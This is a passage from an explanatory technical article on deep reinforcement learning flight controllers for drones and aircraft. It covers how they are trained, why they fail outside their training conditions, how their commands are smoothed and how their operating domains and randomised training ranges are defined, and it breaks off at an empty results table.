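# Deep reinforcement learning for flight control: how controllers generalise and fail outside their training conditions

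## How a learned flight controller is built and trained

A flight controller is the software that turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into commands for its control surfaces and engines. Engineers usually derive the control law from equations for how the aircraft responds. Deep reinforcement learning replaces that derivation with trial and error. A neural network flies a simulated aircraft repeatedly, each attempt receives a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network until the scores stop rising. The finished network is called the policy, and it maps measurements to commands.

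Learned controllers are appealing for flight where the simple equations stop working, such as in steep banks, at high angles of attack or with a damaged wing. The field is young. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier work that used deep reinforcement learning to control the attitude of a fixed-wing drone. The central difficulty is that a simulator produces only some of the conditions an aircraft will meet.

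### The control loop

Every flight controller, learned or not, works in a loop. Sensors measure the aircraft's state, including its roll, pitch and yaw angles, how fast those angles are changing, and its airspeed. The controller compares these values with their targets and issues a command. Actuators (the servos that move the control surfaces, and the throttle) carry out the command with some lag and within physical limits. The aircraft responds to the actuators and the wind, and the sensors measure its state again. A small drone's autopilot typically repeats this loop 100 times a second, but actuators are slower. In the simulator that Bøhn and colleagues built, a control surface needs at least 0.3 seconds, or 30 cycles of the loop, to move from one end of its range to the other.

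Most autopilots split the work between a fast inner loop, which sets body rates, attitude or motor speeds, and a slower guidance layer above it, which sets the path. Dally and van Kampen (2022), in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault-Tolerant Flight Control*, trained one policy for each layer of a simulated Cessna Citation business jet. The guidance policy compares the altitude with its target and sets a target pitch angle, which the inner-loop policy reaches by moving the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A guidance mistake sends the aircraft to the wrong place, usually with time to correct it, but an inner-loop mistake can put the aircraft out of control within seconds. Results for learned guidance on top of a conventional inner loop may therefore look like stronger evidence for learned flight control than they are.

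### One training task, step by step

Bøhn and colleagues use a simulated Skywalker X8, a small flying wing. The policy has to bring the aircraft from whatever state it is in to a target roll angle, pitch angle and airspeed.

At each step the policy receives an observation containing airspeed, roll and pitch, the angular rates, and the errors between current and target values. The network has no memory, so the researchers also supplied the values from several recent steps, and found that five worked well. The policy's action is three numbers between −1 and 1, one each for elevator, aileron and throttle, which the software scales to the actuators' real range. The simulator then advances by a hundredth of a second and returns a reward.

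The reward here is never positive. At each step, errors in roll, pitch and airspeed each subtract up to 0.3, and rapidly changing actuator commands subtract up to 0.1. An airspeed error of 5 m/s subtracts 0.2. The airspeed penalty reaches its maximum at an error of 7.5 m/s, so it does not distinguish between errors larger than that.

Each training episode was one attempt lasting at most 20 seconds. It began with the aircraft in the air in a random state, which could include a roll of 150° (nearly upside down) and any airspeed from 12 to 30 m/s. Early episodes started close to the target, and later ones covered the full range. There was no wind during training. The policy stopped improving after about two million steps, equivalent to about five and a half hours of simulated flight, which took about an hour to run on a desktop computer.

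What the training algorithm tries to maximise is the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, which Dally and van Kampen used at 100 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead counts less than 1% as much. E is the average over random starting states, random targets, and the random variation that training adds to the policy's actions. Because E is an average, a policy can have a high average return and still lose the aircraft in rare conditions.

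Most of the studies here train the policy with one of two algorithms. Both algorithms also train a second network, the critic, which estimates the expected return from a given situation. The algorithm uses this estimate as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better or worse than usual.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, then makes several passes over it, raising the probability of actions that did better than the critic estimated and lowering the probability of those that did worse. During these passes, the policy can drift so far from the one that gathered the data that the batch no longer describes it. To limit this drift, PPO uses clipping: it compares each action's new probability with its old one and does not reward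 the policy for pushing the ratio outside a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, PPO with clipping scored 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, the score was −0.39, which was negative because training went badly wrong on one task.

Dally and van Kampen used soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience in a memory buffer and learns from random samples of it, including steps flown by earlier versions of the policy. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness, so training favours the most varied behaviour that still earns a high return. This keeps the search from settling too early on one way of flying, and Dally and van Kampen credit it with part of their controller's robustness. Two critics each estimate future return, and the algorithm uses the lower estimate because a single critic tends to overestimate.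 Training was still unreliable. The altitude policy's performance dropped sharply at times, even late in training, and Dally and van Kampen repeated the training of both policies until they had satisfactory ones. Their results therefore describe selected policies, and another run of the same training process might well have produced worse ones.

### How it differs from a gain-scheduled controller

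The usual classical alternative is gain scheduling, which *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (Shin, He and Tsourdos, 2019) describes and proposes to replace. Engineers pick a set of trim points, which are steady flight conditions at particular speeds, altitudes and angles of attack. They approximate the aircraft's behaviour near each point with linear equations and choose gains, the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to an error. In flight, the software interpolates between the gains for the nearest points.

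Gain scheduling assumes that the aircraft behaves almost linearly near each design point and that the engineers' model of it is about right. The first assumption is less accurate when the aircraft is strongly nonlinear or its roll and pitch are strongly coupled, and a wide flight envelope requires many design points. Dally and van Kampen add that gain scheduling cannot deal with sudden changes such as failures, because it relies on known dynamics. That seems too strong, since any feedback loop with enough stability margin can tolerate some change, but the schedule has no gains designed for a failure such as a jammed rudder.

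A learned policy needs no linear approximation. The literature calls PPO and SAC "model-free" because they never use the equations of motion directly, although the simulator does. Bøhn and colleagues took their aerodynamic data from wind-tunnel measurements and flow computations, then extended the model to large angles of attack with flat-plate theory that no experiment had validated for this aircraft. Everything the policy learned about flying at those angles came from that theory. Reinforcement learning moves the assumptions about the aircraft into the simulator, and also assumes that the reward captures what the designer wants.

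The bigger difference is in what the designer knows before the first flight. With gain scheduling, an engineer can compute the phase margin at every design point, which is the extra phase lag (in practice, extra delay) that the loop can take before it becomes unstable. The engineer knows less about what happens between the points, but knows where they are and what each gain does. Dally and van Kampen's inner policy contains a little over 5,000 adjustable numbers, none of which means much alone. Its designer has a record of how it flew in the conditions the simulation covered. Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh (2022) write in *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* that nobody could mathematically analyse the stability of older controllers consisting of a single neural network, and they judged that approach unsafe for important missions.

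Shin and colleagues kept a standard three-loop autopilot for a simulated supersonic airframe and trained a network only to choose its four gains from the angle of attack, speed and altitude. Engineers can still analyse such a controller with classical tools, and Shin and colleagues report that it met the usual margins in numerical checks. They also report that it flew more steadily than a gain-scheduled controller, but they concede that they had not chosen the gain-scheduled controller's design points optimally, so the comparison somewhat favours the network.

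### Training distribution, novelty and the reality gap

The training distribution is the range of vehicles, weather, tasks and starting states in training, and how often each occurred. For the Skywalker policy, it contains one airframe at one mass, starting airspeeds from 12 to 30 m/s, and still air. Starting at 35 m/s or flying in a light breeze is therefore out of distribution.

Training coverage depends on which parameter values occur together, as well as on the range of each parameter. If training varies the aircraft's mass only in calm air, and the wind only at the standard mass, then a heavy aircraft in a strong wind is out of distribution, even though each value appeared in training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this case combinatorial interpolation and distinguishes it from extrapolation, where some value lies outside the training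 range. With a dozen varying parameters there are a great many such untested combinations, and a table of minimum and maximum values does not show any of them.

A policy works zero-shot when it flies a new vehicle or performs a new task with no further training. A policy with memory can still count as zero-shot, because it can adjust its commands during a flight while its weights stay fixed. A common measure of generalisation is the average return in training conditions minus the average return in test conditions. The survey recommends reading this gap only alongside the test return, since a policy that acts at random does about equally badly in both conditions and so has a gap near zero.

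It also helps to distinguish new conditions, new vehicles and new tasks. Gusts, thin air or a sensor delay of 30 milliseconds (three control steps at 100 Hz) are new conditions for the same aircraft doing the same task. A different wing or a much heavier airframe makes a new vehicle. Chasing a moving target is a new task if the controller was trained only to hold an attitude. Failures don't fit these categories well, because they in effect change the vehicle mid-flight, whereas the survey's formal framework holds the vehicle's properties constant within an episode.

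A controller's success in one kind of new condition is poor evidence that it will handle another, and even results for the same kind can conflict. In simulation, Bøhn and colleagues trained a policy with a single target per episode and found that it followed changing targets without trouble. Shin and colleagues, also in simulation, found that a network trained from scratch to command the control fin directly could not follow reference signals unlike those in training, while a version that chose the controller gains could. The results probably differ for several reasons. The Skywalker policy was trained on randomly chosen targets, whereas Shin and colleagues used one fixed command on an inherently unstable airframe. General research on reinforcement learning is of limited help here. Of the 55 benchmark environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state but only 19 vary the dynamics, which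 a change of mass or wing would alter.

The reality gap is the difference between a policy's behaviour in the simulator and on the real aircraft. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for the mismatch between the simulated and real environments, and calls the resulting difference in a policy's return the performance gap, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The mismatch often arises because mass and aerodynamic properties are hard to measure exactly, sensor readings arrive late, and turbulence is too chaotic for simplified models to reproduce. Battery voltage also sags under load, which leaves the motors weaker than a simulator without a battery model predicts. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a perfect simulator is unachievable, and unnecessary if the policy tolerates the differences. One way to train a policy to tolerate them is domain randomisation,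 which varies the simulator's physical parameters between episodes.

Being out of distribution and crossing the reality gap are separate problems. A simulated test with 20% more mass than in training is out of distribution, but it involves no real aircraft. Flying the real aircraft in calm air at its training mass crosses the reality gap, even though the conditions are nominally within the training range.

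### Where learned controllers have flown

Most real flights under learned control have been on small drones. The best-known results come from racing, where quadrotor policies trained in simulation have outperformed human champions, as Aljalbout and colleagues recount. Fixed-wing flights are fewer. *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) cites field experiments with learned attitude control on drones and flight tests of online learning on an aircraft in CS-25, the European certification category for large aeroplanes. Machine-learning agents have also flown a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard. Many published controllers have been tested only in simulation, including the path-following controller in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which left flight tests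 to future work.

Neural networks were used in flight control before deep reinforcement learning. Emami and colleagues describe a NASA and Boeing programme that flew them on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009. Those networks estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics or corrected a conventional controller during flight, so the programme provides little evidence about policies that learn the whole control task in simulation.

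*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a policy trained in simulation on a real fixed-wing drone that had to intercept another aircraft. In the first flights, the moving target kept leaving the field of view, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the perception system was at fault. They switched to virtual targets, which removed perception as a factor, and flew six runs at a stationary target and eight at a moving one. The policy now flew much as it had in simulation, except after interception. Simulated episodes ended at that moment, so the policy had no training in what to do next. In the real flights, the drone passed through the virtual target and kept going, and in three of the six stationary runs the policy then commanded an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view.

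## Why a trained controller can fail in conditions it has not seen

The interception drone that flew on past its virtual target failed for the simplest reason, which is that its training had not covered flight beyond that point. Other mechanisms are less obvious, and some operate even when every measurement resembles those seen in training.

### Commands that training never shaped

Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its return in the states that the simulated aircraft visits. In any other state the network still produces a command, because it computes an output for every input, but that command comes from weights tuned for other situations. In flight, the controller can therefore give a firm but wrong command at an attitude or speed from which the aircraft could have recovered.

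The clearest experiment used simulated walking robots rather than aircraft. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained ten policies with each of several algorithms, let one policy start a run, and handed control to another partway through. They took the handover states only from high-scoring runs, so the original policy could almost always have carried on. On a simulated humanoid, policies trained with PPO failed in 3.9% of ordinary runs but in 81.6% of handovers from other PPO policies. For policies trained with SAC, the failure rate rose from 0.9% to 38%. The robot, simulator and task stayed the same, but each policy had learned its own posture for balancing, and the states it visited barely overlapped with those of the others.

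How much the failure rate rises depends on how stable the body is. On a four-legged robot that seldom falls over, PPO's failure rate rose only from about 1% to 3.5%. A quadrotor in a steep tilt or a wing near the stall seems closer to the humanoid, but this is a guess. Training from a wider range of starting states helps. Lan and colleagues cut SAC's handover failures to less than a third in most settings by restarting some training episodes from states the policy had reached earlier in training.

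### Extrapolation in a straight line

The network's behaviour outside its training range depends partly on how it is built. The drone-racing policy in *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. A network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces, and far enough outside the training range, the last piece continues indefinitely.

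Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this happens quickly. Along any direction v away from the origin, the output f satisfies

f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → β·h as t grows,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. In their experiments, the networks became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range. They continued a linear target function correctly if the training data covered every direction, but made much larger errors if one input had stayed constant during training. They failed on curved targets such as a quadratic.

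Many relationships in flight are nonlinear. Aerodynamic force, for example, grows with the square of airspeed, so the right control deflection is not a linear function of speed. Beyond the training range, the policy's command can therefore move steadily away from the right one until it reaches the actuator's limit. The control surface or motor is then held at one end of its range. While it is there, small changes in the aircraft's state no longer change the command, so the aircraft has no working feedback through that actuator.

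Applying this result to flight is an inference, because the theorem covers extremely wide two-layer networks that fit fixed examples with squared error, whereas a flight policy is narrower, often deeper, and trained on estimated returns. Using smoother units may not avoid the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also diverged on both sides of its training data, although a single GELU flattens out on one side.

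### Small errors that build on themselves

A flight controller's mistakes change what it observes next, unlike an image classifier's. A slightly wrong command moves the aircraft into a state slightly less like those in training, where the next command is less reliable, so the errors compound. In flight, this would look like several seconds of good tracking followed by a rapid departure from controlled flight.

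Training rules can make the problem worse. Ferede and colleagues ended a simulated episode whenever the drone missed a gate. One of their policies, trained on a single fixed model of a drone with 3-inch propellers, passed 46 gates in each 12-second simulated run but only 5 to 7 on the real drone. After its first miss, the real drone was in a situation the policy had never met in training. The flights did not separate the effect of the original model error from the effect of the unfamiliar states that followed, so it is still an inference that errors led the policy into unfamiliar states, where it made further errors. The handover experiments support only the second part of that inference, because they placed policies in unfamiliar states instead of letting them drift there.

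Feedback can also help an aircraft recover from a disturbance. *RAPTOR* (2025) presents a single policy meant to fly many different quadrotors. In one test, a hard hit from below tilted a hovering drone past 90°, and it lost height before the policy recovered it.

### Changes the policy cannot observe

A policy without memory gives the same command whenever it receives the same observation. A drop in battery voltage, a different propeller or a slower radio link can change which command is right without changing any measurement at that instant. The command is then wrong even though the observation is well within the training range. A loss of thrust would make the aircraft sink or fall behind its path, while extra delay or controls stronger than those in training would make it oscillate.

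The most direct evidence concerns delay. In *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022) trained policies in a simple simulator and tested them in one with more accurate aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond control delay. Policies that set the thrust of each rotor directly had an average hover error of about 11 cm, against 1 cm for similar policies tested in the simulator they had trained in. On each of the four fastest trajectories, at least one of the ten rotor-level policies crashed. Policies that set only the total thrust and body rates, and left the individual rotors to a conventional inner loop, completed every trajectory. Delay and aerodynamics changed together in that test, but the rotor-level policies were also more sensitive to delay in a separate test. The real drone had a latency of 60 milliseconds, and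 the researchers could not fly the rotor-level policies on it.

Other teams have had the same problem with hardware. The policy in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), which lands a shape-changing drone on its wheels, worked on the real vehicle only after training included a 20-millisecond observation delay and a model of the motors. *E2E-Fly* (2026) attributes high-frequency oscillation and even complete loss of control to unmodelled communication delay.

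Giving the policy the missing information may not solve the problem. Ferede and colleagues tried adding recent commands, recent states and even the true values of the drone's physical parameters to the observation. To their surprise, none of these clearly improved training. However, *RAPTOR*'s policy, which has memory, flew a quadrotor fitted with a mixture of two-blade and three-blade propellers, although its training never included rotors with different thrust curves on one vehicle.

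### A constructed example: one controller on two drones

Stronger controls can make a stable aircraft unstable. A short calculation shows how, using a constructed example rather than a flight test, with measurements from Ferede and colleagues for a 3-inch and a 5-inch drone. Both drones have a motor lag of 0.04 seconds. The first rotor's pitch parameter, the angular acceleration it can produce at full speed, is 217 on the smaller drone and 573 on the larger, a ratio of 2.64.

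Suppose a simple controller commands a pitching moment in proportion to the error in pitch rate. An error that travels once around this feedback loop changes according to

L(s) = K e^(−sT) / (s(0.04s + 1)).

K is the loop gain, which combines the controller's gain with the strength of the drone's controls, and is 20 per second on the smaller drone. T is the total delay, 0.025 seconds (25 milliseconds). This value is plausible because *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained its policy on delays from 4 to 36 milliseconds. The factor 1/s appears because the motors produce angular acceleration, which builds up into a rate over time.

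The phase margin depends on the crossover frequency ω, at which an oscillating error returns from its trip around the loop at its original size. Setting the size of L to 1 gives

K = ω √(1 + (0.04ω)²), or 0.0016ω⁴ + ω² − K² = 0.

For K = 20, ω² = (−1 + √(1 + 0.0064 × 400)) / 0.0032 ≈ 277, so ω ≈ 16.6 radians per second. If the total phase lag at that frequency reaches 180°, the controller's corrections arrive so late that they reinforce the error.

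| | Smaller drone | Controls 2.64 times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Loop gain K | 20 per second | 52.8 per second |
| Crossover frequency ω | 16.6 rad/s | 32.3 rad/s |
| Lag from the build-up of rate | 90° | 90° |
| Lag from the motors, arctan(0.04ω) | 33.7° | 52.3° |
| Lag from the delay, 0.025ω in degrees | 23.8° | 46.3° |
| Total lag | 147.5° | 188.6° |
| Phase margin | about 32° | about −9° |

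The stronger controls make the loop unstable. The drone would pitch back and forth about five times a second, swinging further each time, until its motors reached their limits. The delay is still 25 milliseconds, but it adds nearly twice as much phase lag because the crossover frequency has nearly doubled.

For the other three rotors, the same ratio ranges from about 2.0 to 3.3, so 2.64 is only representative. Excess gain also cannot explain every failed transfer. In simulation, the policies that Ferede and colleagues trained for either drone crashed on the other in almost every run. Moving a policy to the weaker drone lowers the loop gain, which in this example would make the loop sluggish but stable. Perhaps those policies crashed because they could not turn tightly enough for the course.

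### What a classical controller does differently

The classical fixed-gain controller in the example also fails, but its designer can calculate the limit beforehand, as with gain scheduling. This loop becomes unstable when K reaches about 44, so it can tolerate control strength rising by a factor of nearly 2.2. At the original gain, it can tolerate about 34 milliseconds of extra delay. Anyone who had measured the larger drone would know before flying it that a factor of 2.64 is too high and that the gain must be reduced. The calculation's accuracy depends on the model, but it gives the designer a specific number to check.

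Kaufmann and colleagues also tested two versions of model predictive control under the same mismatch. This classical method uses a model of the drone to repeatedly compute the best commands over a short horizon. The version that commanded individual rotor thrusts crashed on two of the fast trajectories, while the version that commanded body rates flew all of them. In that comparison, the type of command seems to have mattered more than whether the controller was learned.

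A learned policy's local gain is the slope of its command with respect to the error. That slope can vary from state to state, so the policy has no single K. In a ReLU network, the slope changes at every boundary between linear pieces, and it is zero where the command has saturated. If a policy replaced the fixed gain in the example loop, and its slope were three times as large in a hard bank as near hover, the loop would be unstable in the bank, even on the drone the policy was trained for. Engineers can calculate margins for a trained policy at particular states, but a good margin at one state does not guarantee the same at others.

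### Abrupt commands

Policies that behave almost like switches have the steepest local gains. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports this behaviour even in a toy problem with no physics. In that problem, the action is added to the current value, so the ideal action equals the remaining error. The learned policies instead pushed hard in one direction or the other and oscillated around the target. The reward was higher when the error closed quickly, and it did not penalise hard switching.

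A policy trained in a simulator with ideal actuators can learn to change its commands faster than real motors can respond. *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a thrust command that jumps from maximum to zero in one time step, which may cause no trouble in simulation but can destabilise a real drone. A motor with a lag of 0.04 seconds completes only about 63% of a commanded change in that time, and a policy running at 100 Hz has issued four more commands by then. The symptoms are rapid oscillation in the motor commands, hot motors and a short flight time.

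Flight tests have shown these symptoms. The same group's second paper, *How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020), examines an earlier training framework called Neuroflight. Neuroflight had produced dozens of policies in simulation, but only one was controllable on the real drone. With that policy, the motor commands oscillated at about 330 Hz and the drone drew 22.87 amps, compared with 8.07 with a tuned PID controller, the standard classical design. The policy's tracking error was nearly the same as the PID controller's, so a test that measured only tracking would have missed the oscillation and the high current.

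The evidence that missing actuator dynamics cause such failures is weaker. In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025), also a simulation study, a policy trained with simplified dynamics performed poorly once the simulator included motor lag and saturation. The paper suggests that on-off commands may be the cause, but it did not isolate their effect. Chen and colleagues found that errors in motor lag had little effect on flight performance, while errors in thrust had a large effect. Their policy commanded body rates through an inner loop and received a reward for smoothness, which probably made it less sensitive to errors in lag.

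### Making the commands smoother

Filtering the policy's output, the obvious remedy, can make control worse. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a trained policy in the toy problem, two kinds caused overshoot and oscillation and a third caused a complete loss of control. The policy had been trained on a system that responded immediately to its actions. A filter also adds lag, which reduces phase margin.

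They had more success by changing the training objective. Their method, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), subtracts two penalties from the usual objective J:

J_CAPS = J − λ₁‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ₂‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

Here sₜ is the current state and s̄ₜ is a randomly chosen state close to it. The first penalty discourages changes in command from one step to the next (temporal smoothing). The second discourages different commands in nearly identical states (spatial smoothing), which amounts to limiting the local gain. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

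The group's other method, RE+AL, changes the reward and the observation. The reward multiplies scores from 0 to 1 for tracking, smoothness and thrust, so accurate tracking cannot make up for rough commands. The policy also receives its own previous command, which it needs to determine how much the next one differs. Training stops after about a million steps because policies trained for longer did better in simulation but often worse on the drone.

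Both papers report flight tests on the same drone:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Best Neuroflight policy | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| RE+AL | 4.20 | 5.86 |
| CAPS, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| CAPS, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS drew almost 80% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was nearly twice as large. RE+AL saved almost as much current and tracked better than the PID controller, although some of its policies jolted in roll or pitch when the pilot asked for a large change in yaw. Every RE+AL policy was fit to fly, which may matter more than the averages, since the Neuroflight figures come from a single policy hand-picked as fit to fly.

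Chen and colleagues penalise the difference between successive commands to make them smoother, but warn that too strong a penalty prevents the sharp manoeuvres that difficult courses need. Smoother commands may also help a policy move between vehicles because, according to *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different drones' inner loops can follow gentle commands more accurately. *Deep deterministic policy gradient with symmetric data augmentation* (2024) reports that researchers have since adapted the smoothing method CAPS to the Cessna Citation and to the Flying-V, a V-shaped aircraft.

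Designers can also add the missing actuator dynamics to the simulator. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) estimated the delays from data collected on the real vehicle, then applied them to both the commands and the joint measurements during training. The policy therefore learns with these delays present, but not with any that the designers did not measure.

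## Choosing the range of vehicles and courses to train on

A simulator covers only the conditions its designers thought to list. The written list of conditions in which a learned component has to work is called its operational design domain. Designers should write it before choosing a training range that covers it. Both steps are harder than they look, mainly because conditions occur in combination.

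### Writing down the conditions

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups the variables under environment, operation and system health. Environmental variables include air temperature, pressure, wind, ice and dust, plus brightness and blur if the component uses a camera. Operational variables describe the aircraft's motion and include altitude, speed, angle of attack and roll rate. For system health, the designers state whether the component must keep working with worn parts, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Each variable needs a range and, where it matters, a record of how often each value occurs.

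For a small drone, the failures in the previous section suggest adding battery voltage, control delay and motor lag. Here is part of a constructed example for a delivery drone:

| Variable | Range | How it depends on other variables |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude above sea level | 0 to 2,000 m | |
| Air temperature | −5 to 35 °C | Usually falls with altitude |
| Air density | 0.90 to 1.32 kg/m³ | Follows almost entirely from altitude and temperature |
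| Cargo | 0 to 2 kg | At most 1 kg in winds above 8 m/s |
| Wind | 0 to 12 m/s | At most 8 m/s with more than 1 kg of cargo |
| Battery voltage | 14.0 to 16.8 V | Falls with remaining charge, cold and motor load |
| Failed motors | None | |

The right-hand column is the difficult one. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates parameter ranges from the relations between parameters, and points out that the relations can be almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complicated as weather.

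An operational design domain applies to one component, whereas a flight envelope gives the speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which the whole aircraft can fly, whatever controls it. The design domain may cover only part of the envelope, and it includes conditions the envelope leaves out, such as sensor failures. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component that works only during takeoff, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. If the designers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level, they can restrict the neural network to altitudes of zero and above, but something else has to handle the remaining takeoffs. The Mach limit might also be too low, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff.

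The training distribution differs from both, because it describes what the simulator produced. Designers may make it wider than the design domain to allow for modelling errors, or accidentally leave gaps in it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) derives the component's design domain from the operating conditions of the whole system and records it as ranges and distributions, so developers can check the training data against it. The record also matters after training, because EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that the system operates safely within the declared domain.

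Leaving a relevant variable out of the domain is worse than setting a range too narrowly. If the takeoff component's domain lists altitude and Mach number but not air temperature, Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet looks normal, even though it may require a different response if the air is warmer or colder than in training. Kaakai and colleagues call such cases novelties and warn that a monitor may be unable to detect them in flight. A monitor can check only the variables its designers knew to include.

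### Why separate ranges mislead

Suppose the training range covers ten independent parameters, and on any given flight each one has a 95% chance of lying within its range. Checked one at a time, every parameter looks well covered. The chance that all ten are in range together is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

so about 40% of flights take place at least partly outside the training range. Real parameters are seldom independent. Depending on how they are related, the chance that all ten are in range could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the separate ranges give no way to tell.

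The gaps inside the range are much larger. Take the corner where each of the ten parameters lies in the top tenth of its range. If the simulator draws each parameter independently and uniformly, an episode lands in that corner with probability

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰.

Ferede and colleagues trained each of their drone-racing policies for 100 million time steps, with episodes of up to 1,200 steps. That makes roughly 83,000 episodes, or more if many ended early. The chance that any of 83,000 episodes has all ten parameters in the top tenth of their ranges is about 1 in 120,000. There are 1,024 combinations in which each parameter is in either its top or its bottom tenth, and the chance of visiting any of them is still under 1%. A run of this length produces about eight episodes in which four chosen parameters are all in their top tenths, and probably none or one in which five are.

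A policy can fly well in a corner of the training range that was never sampled, because networks often interpolate successfully between examples. But training gives the designer no evidence of whether it will. The corners may also contain the hardest vehicles to fly, such as a heavy drone with weak, slow motors and a drained battery. Even if such a corner were sampled once, one bad result in 83,000 would hardly affect the average return.

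Recorded flight data can help fill in the joint ranges, but the result depends on the shape designers draw around the data. A box made of separate ranges includes every combination of values within those ranges, even impossible ones. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points, also includes any empty regions between them. Christensen and colleagues tested this on data from a collision-avoidance system. They removed all the recorded states in one region and checked whether a boundary drawn around the rest would wrongly include that region. The convex hull included 54.7% of the test points from the removed region. A boundary that followed the local density of the data included 4.2%, which fell to 0.55% when the researchers marked the region's recorded states as outside.

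The closer-fitting boundary had the opposite weakness and left out roughly 40% of the valid test points for the vertical part of the system, because the recorded states missed large parts of the domain in which the system had to work. It also depends on where data exist, so it would include an unsafe condition that appears often in the records.

Designers can also divide the domain into small boxes and count how many contain a test. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this for vertical collision avoidance in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. They first used the equations of motion to remove combinations that could not matter, such as a large difference in altitude only a few seconds before two aircraft pass each other, which cannot turn into a collision. They then listed the boxes that no test had reached so engineers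 could run new scenarios there.

This method reduced the space they had to check by about 60%, which is useful but small compared with how fast the number of boxes grows. The study divided its four continuous variables into 100, 32, 32 and 60 parts, making about 6.1 million boxes before any reduction, and had 1.97 million recorded states to fill them. Adding one more variable with ten divisions would multiply the number of boxes by ten. A box also counts as covered after a single test, which Stefani and colleagues acknowledge does not guarantee correct behaviour throughout the box.

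### Randomising the vehicle

Domain randomisation turns a chosen range into training experience. In drone racing it works as follows:

1. Engineers measure the real drone. Ferede and colleagues flew each drone manually and fitted the parameters of a simulator to the flight data.
2. They give each parameter a probability distribution, either a small interval around the measured value or a broad one that covers several vehicles.
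3. At the start of an episode, the simulator draws a value for every parameter and keeps those values until the episode ends.
4. The policy flies the resulting drone without being told the values. Ferede and colleagues ran 100 simulated drones in parallel.
5. PPO updates the policy using the combined experience, and new episodes bring new drones.

If ξ stands for one complete set of parameters, the policy now maximises its return averaged over all the drones in the range, E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]. The best single policy can never beat a collection of specialists on this average:

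max_π E_ξ[J(π, ξ)] ≤ E_ξ[max_π J(π, ξ)]

On the right-hand side, each drone gets the policy that suits it best. The difference between the two sides is the performance lost by using one policy for every drone. This loss is small if similar commands work for the whole range, and large if a command that suits one drone would crash another. A policy with memory can reduce the loss by identifying during flight which drone it is controlling.

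Ferede and colleagues tested how widening the training range affects performance on a figure-eight course with seven square gates, each 1.5 metres wide. They used two drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half the larger one's thrust-to-weight ratio, and its motors spin about 50% faster. For each drone, they trained four policies, varying the drone's measured parameters by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% in either direction. They trained a ninth, general policy on ranges broad enough to include both drones. They flew each of the nine policies 1,000 times on each drone in simulation. If a policy could fly a drone in simulation, they also tested it on the real drone in three 12-second flights.

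| Policy | Simulated crashes, 3-inch | Simulated crashes, 5-inch | Gates passed per real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
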